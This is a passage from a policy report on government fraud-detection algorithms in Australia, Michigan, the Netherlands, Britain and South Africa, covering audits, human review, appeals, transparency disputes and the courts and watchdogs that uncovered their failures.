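The risk model influenced which other applications officials examined. It learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, as was the tax authority's use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores.

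This is good evidence that nationality affected who was checked, but much weaker evidence of how many families lost their benefits because of the model, since the authority found cases in other ways too. The model also had no influence on how much of the benefit the authority reclaimed once a check found a gap in a parent's records.

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and many had lost more than that.

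### Testing the whole process

A conventional model audit compares a system's flags with what later checks found. For Robodebt and MiDAS, this comparison would have been circular, because the software produced both the flag and the finding. If an auditor had counted every debt as a correct flag, Robodebt's online system would have had a precision of at least 76% in January 2017. The same audit method would have counted every unanswered MiDAS questionnaire as a confirmed case of fraud. A code check might also have missed the problem with averaging, because the software divided by 26 correctly.

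An auditor would have learned more from cases in which the truth was already known. DHS had thousands of them, because its staff had spent years reviewing files and asking employers what they had paid. It could have run the averaging formula on those files and compared the resulting debts with what staff had found. Since staff had chosen those files for their large discrepancies, DHS would also have needed a random control sample.

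DHS could have shown that the method was unsound by testing it on just one invented claimant who earned A$13,000 before going on benefit and reported everything correctly. This claimant owed nothing, so any debt would have shown that the scheme could accuse people who told the truth. Testing MiDAS on the man with six weeks of wages would have shown the same problem.

A test of the process also has to check what happens after the letters are sent. In the Australian trials, about 60% of people didn't make contact. DHS could have tried to reach a random sample of them and worked out what they owed from their real fortnightly earnings. The IRS could do the same with its own unanswered letters.

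Michigan also needed a separate test of its fraud findings. Before collecting any money, it could have asked experienced staff to judge 20 randomly chosen findings without seeing the computer's decision. If 85% of all the findings were wrong, the staff would have rejected about 17 of the 20, and the chance of their upholding half or more would have been less than one in a thousand.

An ordinary model audit would have been more useful in the Netherlands. It would have found nationality among the inputs and could have measured how much nationality raised people's scores. But removing nationality would not have changed the recovery rule or the group investigations. An auditor would have had to trace a small error through to the final demand to find the main cause of the enormous debts. In the example above, a €200 gap in a mother's records becomes a €9,000 debt, no matter how accurate the model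 that selected her is.

These tests only help if officials act on the results. DHS knew from its trials that most people didn't reply, but it launched the full online system without properly evaluating those trials. The proposal to the Australian cabinet left out averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled DSS staff while they were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

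The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a separate body the power to audit such decisions. An outsider with access to Robodebt's rules could have tested them on the A$13,000 example without DHS's permission or anyone's personal records.

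## Human review, notice and appeal

Agencies often defend their models by saying that a person makes the final decision. DWP says this about its advances model and the AI it is testing for Targeted Case Review. But a person's involvement doesn't by itself guarantee accurate decisions. In Michigan, the unemployment agency reversed 44% of the MiDAS fraud findings that it had referred to an investigator.

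### What a reviewer needs to correct a model

To catch a model's error, a reviewer usually needs information the model didn't have. If a wage record covers the wrong month, the model will treat the claim as wrong, and so will any official who reads the same record. Only independent evidence, such as a payslip or a call to the employer, will reveal the mistake.

Getting that evidence takes time. An official who has to close 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, enough to compare two figures on a screen but not to wait for an employer to call back. The official also needs the authority to clear a flag. If that requires a manager's signature and upholding the flag doesn't, officials have a reason to uphold it.

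Reviewers also need a mix of flagged and unflagged claims, as DWP's reviewers get, so that they don't treat every claimant as a suspect.

An agency can truthfully say that a human decided every case even if its reviewers miss many of the model's errors. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims, 800 of which are legitimate. Reviewers who clear 90% of the legitimate claims leave 80 people wrongly accused, while reviewers who trust the flags and clear only half leave 400.

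The share of flags that reviewers overturn doesn't show how well the reviewers catch wrongful flags. A rate of 40% could mean that they missed half of the wrongful flags, or that the model made fewer mistakes and they caught nearly all of them. A better test is to give the same files to two groups of officials and tell only one group that a model flagged them. If that group refuses 30% of the claims and the other refuses 18%, being told about the flag accounts for the 12-percentage-point difference.

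Reviewers also need to record their reasons. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a database and draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. Staff kept no record of why they chose their search terms or rejected a candidate, so nobody could determine how much their judgments had contributed to this gap.

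### Experiments on how people use scores

Fraud examiners may trust a risk score too much or look mainly for the kinds of fraud they already know, as Ugale (2026) warns in *Bias in the Loop*. Research from other fields gives some idea of how large these effects can be.

Much of the evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of people who used decision-support software. Wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, people who were wrong 20% of the time on their own would be wrong about 25% of the time with bad advice.

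Even an accurate score can change what a decision-maker cares about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials deciding on pretrial release or government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more cautious about lending, and this shift cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial cases, the score made them react more strongly to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A benefit official who sees a fraud score might likewise give less weight to a claimant's need for the money.

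People may also follow advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true in the second, with 904 participants, but people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

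The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such selective use. The researchers suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also have given the answers they thought looked best, which is easier in a survey than with a full caseload.

Judges' decisions in Kentucky show a similar pattern to the second experiment. A state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this disparity because it came from the judges' overrides.

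Human judgment can also catch a model's errors and reduce disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help them decide which calls about possible abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. Workers followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the workers reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

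In another county, giving workers a risk score seemed to reduce racial disparity in their decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which workers had access to the score for only some decisions. Without it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to select Black children with below-median risk for investigation than other children with similar risk. The gap was smaller when they had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some comparisons may include as few as 23, so a percentage for such a small group could be off by about 20 points either way.

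None of these studies tested officials deciding whether someone had committed benefit fraud. Child welfare workers hear the caller's account and see a score, so they have independent evidence that a fraud reviewer may lack. An agency therefore can't assume its reviewers would catch errors as well as the workers in Allegheny County did.

A small pilot may not show how reviewers will respond to fraud scores once an agency extends the model to all claims. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge's response to scores could depend on the design of an experiment. In one model, judges follow the scores more as they see them in more cases. In another, they respond less as the share of high-risk ratings grows, because their capacity is limited. Either effect could also occur among fraud reviewers as a pilot expands.

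### Why review cannot undo unequal selection

Even perfect reviewers can't give people back the time they spent on a check. In this example, two groups make equal numbers of correct claims, but the model flags one group four times as often:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct claims flagged and checked | 400 | 100 |
| Wrongly refused if reviewers make no mistakes | 0 | 0 |
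| Wrongly refused if reviewers are wrong 10% of the time | 40 | 10 |

If reviewers make no mistakes, nobody in either group loses money to a wrong refusal, but 4% of group A still have to send in bank statements and wait, compared with 1% of group B. If reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in both groups, wrong refusals are also four times as common in group A. Wrong refusals would be equally common only if the reviewers' error rate were four times as high for group B, for example 10% of the people checked in group B and 2.5% in group A. Even then, group A would be checked at four times the rate of group B.

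A reviewer who reads the file before anyone contacts the claimant can prevent some of this burden. Dutch officials could do this for student grants, but their choices widened the gap. Reviewers who see only the claims the model flags also can't add claims from group B to balance the checks.

### What a person needs to contest a flag

A claimant can correct an error in her wage record only if she knows about it. A letter that merely asks for evidence of her earnings doesn't identify the discrepancy. A useful letter would tell her that software selected the claim, that an employer reported £610 for May when she declared £430, and that her May payslip would show which figure is right. It should also explain what happens if she doesn't answer.

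People who receive a notice need to know that software was involved because the same fault may affect others. Each Robodebt letter looked like a dispute about one person's income, so recipients had little reason to suspect a faulty formula. An adviser who sees ten similar letters can ask whether they have a common cause.

The time allowed for a response should depend on what the agency asks for. Two weeks may be enough to find last month's payslip but not to get records from a former employer that closed four years ago. The agency should also wait until any appeal ends before recovering the debt. If it deducts £60 a month for a false debt of £1,200 and the appeal takes eight months, the claimant will have paid £480 she didn't owe by the time she wins. Waiting makes some genuine debts harder to collect, but an agency could make an exception where it has evidence that someone is hiding money.

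Whoever decides the appeal should be independent of the original decision, accept new evidence and be free to reject the agency's data. Otherwise the appeal may only confirm that the software followed its instructions.

Many decisions can be wrong even when few people appeal. Michigan later reversed about 70% of the fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. People may not appeal because they didn't see the notice, didn't understand it or didn't have the energy.

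In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court established a right to a hearing before the government cuts off welfare. Gilman argues that such hearings are vital but can't fix a fault that affects thousands of people, and that they are nearly useless if nobody can find out how the system reached its result. Whenever a claimant wins an appeal because of a data or software error, the agency could search for similar cases so that people who never appealed would benefit too.

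### The case for secrecy

Agencies argue that fraudsters would use published details to avoid detection. The argument is strongest against organised groups that file many false claims under stolen identities. If such a group learned that an agency never checks requests below £500, it would ask for £499. But most of what an honest claimant needs is of little use to a fraudster:

| Information | Use to an honest claimant | Use to a fraudster |
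|---|---|---|
| The record that led to the check | Shows what to correct | Little, once the check has begun |
| Error rates by group | Shows whether the system treats people like them worse | Very little |
| The list of inputs | Reveals irrelevant or unlawful ones | Some, if the inputs are easy to fake |
| Exact weights and threshold | Allows experts to reproduce the score | Much, if the inputs are easy to fake |

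The risk of disclosing a model's rules depends largely on whether applicants can change an input by lying. They can invent a rent figure, but they can't easily change the wages an employer reports or their age in an official register. Random checks also limit the damage, because a fraudster who knows every rule still can't be sure of avoiding a check.

An agency can show the full model to a court or auditor in confidence and publish only the results. Britain's IMA examined classified information about DWP's advances model under this kind of arrangement. This is better than no outside check, but the public still can't judge whether the auditor asked the right questions. The IMA's inquiry, for example, left the gap by nationality unexplained. An agency can also release a model after replacing it, although parts of the old one may survive in the new one.

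Sometimes an agency doesn't know how its own software works. According to Galdón-Clavell, the company that supplied Barcelona's employment agency kept its matching and ranking methods secret from the agency. An agency in that position couldn't explain a result to a claimant or a judge, so agencies need the right to inspect a system before they buy it.

### SyRI and a model the judges could not check

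The Dutch government used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law let agencies combine 17 categories of data, including data on work, housing, debts and benefits. If the risk model flagged someone as higher risk, the system produced a report that could lead to an investigation. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them.

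Civil rights groups sued. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But any intrusion into private life has to be proportionate to its purpose, and they couldn't tell whether this one was, because they couldn't check how the model worked or whether it was discriminatory. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which increased the risk of bias, and the law did not require a full independent review before each project. Secrecy counted against the government because it prevented officials from showing that the safeguards worked.

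The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. The ruling didn't ban fraud models in general, and Rotterdam kept using its own until 2021.

### Michigan and the right to a hearing

Michigan claimants argued that the state had taken their tax refunds and wages without due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair hearing. In 2019 a federal appeals court let these claims proceed against agency officials. It held that the claimants had described a violation of clearly established rights, but at that stage it had to assume their account was true.

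In 2023 the same court ruled for the software companies and officials still defending the case on appeal, finding too little evidence that they had caused the faults. People harmed by an unfair system may therefore be unable to hold anyone responsible, especially when an agency and several contractors built it together.

Claimants had more success suing the state itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages for violating their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state then agreed to the US$20 million settlement, so no trial determined exactly what had been unlawful about MiDAS. The court also did not set a maximum error rate or decide how much of a fraud model an agency must disclose.

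### Credit scores in the EU Court of Justice

Two European cases about private credit scores could affect government fraud models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted this rule in the SCHUFA case.

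In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the dispute, banks almost always refused consumers' loan applications when the score was low.

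Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would lose their protection. The credit agency could refuse to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

By the same logic, an official's signature may not make a decision human if the official nearly always follows the score. But the case doesn't settle how the rule applies to fraud flags. The CJEU didn't say how often someone must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. A flag that freezes a family's income has a much greater effect than one that only prompts an official to open a file. The case also involved two separate organisations, whereas a benefits agency often produces the score and makes the decision itself.

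Even a fully automated decision can be lawful if national law authorises it and protects the people affected. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible reason for such a law. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany had a valid law authorising SCHUFA's scores.

The second case concerned what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company that assessed her had used her data and reached its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them.

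The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A benefits agency could tell someone, for example, that it would not have flagged the claim if the two addresses on file had matched. This helps an honest person find a mistake, but it could also help a fraudster avoid detection. An agency can reduce that risk by explaining only the case at hand, after it has secured the evidence.

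If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Trade secrets don't automatically justify telling the person nothing. The CJEU did not decide what the woman should receive, or how much a public agency may withhold to protect fraud investigations. The GDPR separately allows governments to restrict access to data for tax and social security reasons.

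The GDPR guarantees claimants an explanation of automated decisions, so an agency may have to tell them less about their fraud scores if its officials actually make the decisions themselves. Those claimants still need to know which data led to the check.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with very little income. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases and looks for deposits in their bank accounts. If more than R624 comes in during a month, SASSA refuses that month's grant.

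In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court of South Africa found both checks unfair. The databases were out of date, and the bank check counted every deposit as income. If a woman's sister sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, for instance, the system would treat her as too well off for the grant. She couldn't explain this on appeal, because the rules barred any evidence that she had not included in her application.

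The judge struck down both checks and the ban on new evidence, and ordered SASSA to accept applications in person. The government had argued that applicants should keep their details in its databases up to date, but the judge held that this was the government's job. He agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government was using these to save money by excluding eligible people.

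The size of the error is less clear. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that old unemployment data would cause 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, to be rejected. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in the appeal court they put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals against refusals had failed. The 99% figure doesn't show that the refusals were right, because the people deciding those appeals could not consider new evidence.

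Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links a steep fall in recipients to the digital process. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that April, so automation can't account for the whole fall.

The ruling doesn't discuss machine learning or set an acceptable error rate. It also leaves open whether SASSA could lawfully use a better bank check, such as one that let people explain a deposit before being refused. The judge allowed the government to appeal against the whole judgment because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*).

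The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the government's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the grant system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He added that people the system wrongly excluded could appeal and correct their information.

The number of staff needed for human review depends on which cases officials have to read. Spending five minutes a month on each of 15 million people would take 1.25 million hours, or about 8,900 full-time staff. About 8.5 million of them already receive the grant. If 5% of the other 6.5 million disputed their result each month and each dispute took 15 minutes, SASSA would need about 580 staff. More disputes or harder cases would raise that number, but SASSA could keep automated approvals and still have a person examine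 contested refusals.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November. The government was waiting for the judgment before completing its plans for a permanent income grant.

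## Which institutions found the failures

People usually notice when an agency demands money they don't owe, but they can't tell from their own case whether the agency checks people like them more often than others. They would need data on everyone else. Michigan's MiDAS system took wages and tax refunds from people it wrongly accused, and the state stopped its automatic fraud decisions within two years. The Dutch student grant agency, DUO, checked students with a migration background far more often than others for about eleven years before journalists reported it.

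| System | Launch | First credible warning | Official finding | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | 2014, government lawyers | November 2019, Federal Court | November 2019 |
| MiDAS fraud decisions, Michigan | October 2013 | April 2015, claimants' lawsuit | 2016–2017, agency's own review | August 2015 |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | 2013 | March 2017, tax authority's own lawyer | 2019, advisory committee | 2020 |
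| Student grant checks, Netherlands | 2012 | 2023, journalists | March 2024, government apology | 2023 |
| Welfare model, Rotterdam | 2017 | April 2021, city's court of audit | April 2021, same report | 2021 |
| Universal Credit advances model, Britain | 2021–22 | 2023, National Audit Office, citing DWP's checks | July 2025, DWP's own assessment | Still in use in 2026 |

The official finding is the first public confirmation by a court, a public body or the agency itself that a system was unlawful, biased or often wrong. Rotterdam's court of audit found only a risk of bias, so it is debatable whether that counts. Some warning dates are also debatable. For example, a lawyer for Dutch parents had been objecting to the childcare checks since 2014.

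### Courts and tribunals

Lawyers with dozens of clients can notice patterns that individual clients can't see. In Michigan, lawyers for people accused of fraud sued the unemployment agency in federal court in April 2015, and four months later the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer. That October the US Department of Labor, which funds the states' administration of unemployment insurance, told every state not to find fraud based on a computer match alone. The state's auditor general criticised the Michigan agency in 2016, after the automatic decisions had ended.

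In Australia, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, saw the flaw in Robodebt early. Terry Carney, a law professor who had heard such cases for almost 40 years, ruled in March 2017 that an average of someone's yearly income could not prove a debt. He had the claimant's file and the power to cancel the debt, but his ruling didn't bind the benefits agency, DHS, in other cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. DHS could have appealed to a higher level, where the dispute would have become public, but it accepted the rulings against it and kept using averages.

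The government did not renew Carney's appointment that September. There is no proof that his rulings were the reason, but a tribunal member who depends on the government for reappointment is less independent than a judge.

Legal aid lawyers challenged the debts in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS dropped the debt of their first client, Madeleine Masterton, after she sued. The government said it had overpaid their second client, Deanna Amato, by about A$2,750, and had taken her tax refund towards the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded her case, and the court declared that DHS had no valid basis for demanding the money. A week earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Because it conceded Amato's case, there was no trial to establish which officials had known that the method was unlawful.

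Judges can also examine a failure for years and miss it. The Dutch Council of State heard appeals from parents who had lost their childcare benefit. It had the legal skill, independence and binding power to overturn the repayment rule in any of those cases, but it upheld the rule until 2019.

### Ombudsmen, journalists and inquiries

An ombudsman can look at many complaints together. Australia's ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 and reported in April. The report criticised the scheme's confusing letters and poor help for claimants, but it accepted that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had at the time. That was the wrong test, because the problem was that DHS lacked claimants' fortnightly earnings. The Ombudsman also didn't decide whether averaging was lawful, and one official had intentionally misled the office. The government then cited the report to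 defend the scheme. Two months after the report, a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme but couldn't order it.

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose childcare benefits the tax authority had stopped. The Ombudsman found their treatment disproportionately harsh and called for compensation, but couldn't force the authority to pay. Over the next two years, reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws examined documents from parents and officials, and two members of parliament repeatedly questioned ministers. Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages of mostly blacked-out text.

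Unlike the reporters, the Dutch Data Protection Authority could demand records. After investigating for more than a year, it found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully, and later fined it €2.75 million. In autumn 2020, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. In its report, the committee blamed the government, the administrative courts and parliament itself.

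Australia's Royal Commission had similar powers to compel testimony and documents, and used them to establish what officials had known about Robodebt. But the government did not set it up until August 2022, almost three years after the scheme stopped. Such inquiries are good at explaining a failure but usually come too late to prevent the harm.

### Audit offices

An audit office can examine an algorithm without waiting for a complaint. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by government bodies. It checked who was responsible for each one, how the bodies managed the model and data, and whether they protected privacy and security. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen, and two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms and couldn't verify for themselves that the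 algorithms worked properly.

The audit tested how the algorithms were managed more than what results they produced. An algorithm could pass and still be wrong more often about one group, as long as its owner had the right controls. The auditors also chose the nine algorithms deliberately, so the six failures don't show that two-thirds of government algorithms are badly run. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

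Rotterdam's court of audit warned about language inputs in 2021, while the model was in use, and the city suspended the model that year. The auditors did not measure how large the effect of those inputs was, which journalists did two years later.

Few of these bodies could both examine a whole system and stop it:

| Body | Power to demand records | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Australian tribunal members | In the case before them | No, only to cancel that debt |
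| Australian Federal Court | In the case before it | In effect, by declaring the method unlawful |
| Ombudsmen | Across the agency | No |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority | On the use of personal data | Yes |
| Audit offices | Across the agency | No |
| Royal Commission, parliamentary committees | Yes, with sworn testimony | No |
| Journalists and campaign groups | No, only to request information | No |

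Formal powers do not guarantee that an auditor will find failures. Australia's Ombudsman could demand documents but still reached the wrong conclusion. The best measurement of bias came from the journalists in Rotterdam, who had no such powers, using individual records, a copy of the model and people who knew how to run it.

### How Britain's fairness figures came out

Britain's advances model is the only system in the timeline still in use. DWP disclosed the model in its 2021–22 accounts, before publishing any analysis of its effects on different groups, according to Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*. The Public Accounts Committee warned that this secrecy could damage public trust and asked DWP to report to Parliament every year.

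In 2023 the National Audit Office reported some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. DWP was already running a weekly fairness analysis in response, according to UKAuthority. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials also told the committee the technology was still learning and showed bias against some claimants. DWP then promised to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 accounts, according to the Public Law Project.

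DWP carried out an analysis in February 2024, but the accounts contained only its conclusion that there were no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The National Audit Office reports that DWP withheld the results because it thought publishing them would make the model less effective against fraud.

The Public Law Project obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis included the statistically significant disparities that the accounts had left out, but DWP had blacked out which age groups the model flagged more and how the results differed by nationality, Computer Weekly reported. Readers therefore couldn't judge whether DWP's conclusion was defensible.

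In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee warned that a system error could have "wide-scale detrimental impacts on claimants", as the Big Issue reported. The committee told DWP to share the 2024 results. DWP shared them with committee members in a private briefing in June, and in July it published a new assessment based on later data. DWP's most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that the department had written the new version so that it could be published, according to the transcript of the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025).

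The public therefore waited about three years for usable figures, and DWP decided which ones to release, leaving out the model's precision.

### What MPs could and couldn't test

At the same hearing, in December 2025, the MP Sarah Olney asked why the model flagged too many older people and foreign nationals. Neil Couling, who led DWP's work on fraud, said the model was picking out pensioners who could claim legitimately because they had a younger partner. Olney pointed out that the disparity started at age 45. Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners.

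Couling's explanation may be right for people aged 66 and over. It is less convincing for people aged 45 to 65, few of whom are likely to have a pensioner as a partner. The model also flagged couples less often than single claimants overall. The committee didn't have a table of flags by age and relationship status, which would have settled the question.

Couling gave a similar reason for the disparity by nationality. He said that many people from abroad can't claim, and that the model also picks up some who can. His explanation and the IMA's later assurance that nationality was not a risk factor could both be true if the model relies on other information that is more common among people from abroad.

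Couling also told MPs that he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment because fraudsters who pose as disabled people to get higher payments can make a model seem to target disabled people. But an effectiveness assessment could show that the model finds more fraud than random checks and omit who is wrongly flagged. Couling promised to keep publishing the results.

### Four years of information requests

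Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch asked DWP in April 2022 for its data protection assessments of the tools its fraud intelligence service used. DWP refused, then released redacted copies ten months later. The information commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, agreed that DWP could withhold the rest, and Hurfurt appealed.

He lost the appeal, but it still led to disclosures. On the second day of the hearing in May 2024, DWP reconsidered its redactions and agreed to release its risk scores. Most of the document covering the advances model is now public. The First-tier Tribunal did not rule until March 2026, partly because the judge had been ill. Its ruling, *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), criticised DWP's secret assessments for confusing risks to people's data with risks to DWP's own systems.

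DWP had argued that criminals would exploit the withheld details. It offered two examples of organised fraud, one worth £53.9 million, but the tribunal saw no suggestion that either gang had used information about DWP's systems. The tribunal still accepted that criminals change their behaviour when they know where an agency is looking.

The tribunal gave less weight to the public interest in disclosure partly because it believed that DWP did not process data "with reference to protected characteristics". Yet the National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the model uses age, a protected characteristic, because age affects how much an advance is worth. The tribunal had to judge the situation in May 2022, and the model may have changed since. If it hadn't, the tribunal was mistaken about a fact that affected its decision. The tribunal also found that most of the redacted text had nothing to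 do with bias, which is a stronger reason for the ruling.

Other requests have been more successful. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) ordered DWP to disclose a list of the AI tools it planned to enter in the government's public register of algorithms. Without such a list, outsiders may not know which systems to ask about. In February 2026 only 11 of the register's 125 entries mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

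In August 2024 the Public Law Project (2024) sent DWP a formal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity whose clients had lost their Universal Credit payments without warning. The group argued that DWP was acting unlawfully by using automation to suspend payments and screen requests for advances. Such a letter normally comes before a court claim, and a court could order DWP to hand over evidence or stop the practice.

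### When watchdogs rely on one another

Several British bodies have looked at the advances model, but they partly relied on the same evidence. The First-tier Tribunal pointed to the information commissioner and the National Audit Office as the proper checks on DWP's use of data. The IMA visited DWP and saw classified material, but it also drew on reports from those two bodies and on DWP's fairness assessment and public register entry. The National Audit Office took its description of the model's disparities from the same assessment.

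All of them could repeat any mistake in that assessment. For instance, it counts every refusal as a correct flag, so if honest foreign nationals were wrongly refused, its ratios would falsely reassure everyone who relied on them.

The public register adds little because, as Trendall found, DWP's entry mostly repeats what the department had already published and leaves out details in 17 fields. The National Audit Office's latest work, *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026), examined six innovations and praised experiments such as using AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing, but its conclusion does not cover fraud-detection models.

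### How much data an outside auditor needs

An agency can supply the totals an auditor needs to compare groups without handing over anyone's record, as the Dutch statistics office did for student grants. But an auditor with only totals can't check whether officials judged the claims correctly. The auditor also can't examine a combination of characteristics, such as older foreign nationals, unless the agency agrees to produce new figures.

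Individual records allow both, but agencies often remove or alter information in them to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two systems that predicted reoffending and who had health insurance, respectively. They compared access to totals, to individual records with the model's outputs, and to individual records without them. The auditors had the simple task of comparing the model's results between groups, but common methods of reducing or anonymising individual data could make the answers much less accurate.

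Even a small loss of detail in published figures can hide a disparity. DWP's model flagged people aged 45 to 54 at 1.35 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, and people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times that rate. If the department had combined the two older groups and they were equal in size, the published ratio would have been about 2.1. That figure would have hidden the much higher rate for people aged 55 to 65.

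Some agencies may prefer to share synthetic data, meaning invented records with statistical patterns similar to the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues warn that this process can remove unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. Losing those cases makes it harder for an auditor to compare groups. Adding a little random noise to totals does less damage, so an agency that can't release records could start by releasing totals with noise added.

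The researchers add that agencies and companies usually set the terms of access. An auditor who gets poor data can then be criticized for using it. Under a better arrangement, the auditor would name the records needed for a particular test, and an independent body would decide whether the privacy risk justified withholding them.

### Whether outsiders find more than insiders

Agencies can find their own failures, although journalists and campaigners uncovered many of them. In three of the six cases, someone inside government had identified a serious problem before outsiders confirmed it. Government lawyers doubted Robodebt's averaging in 2014. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised in March 2017 that the authority had wronged parents in one of its group investigations and should compensate them. DWP found signs of bias against older claimants in its own tests.

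The insiders in Australia and the Netherlands lacked the power to make anyone act. Robodebt went ahead, and Palmen's managers set her advice aside. Her memo became public only in 2020. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped its pilot after its own tests gave poor results.

The public record also overstates outsiders' share of the discoveries. Suppose agencies build 40 models with serious flaws. Internal tests catch 30 before launch, and the agencies quietly fix or abandon them. Journalists and courts later expose six of the other ten. A researcher who studied only the known scandals would credit outsiders with all six discoveries and insiders with none, although insiders had found five times as many flawed models.

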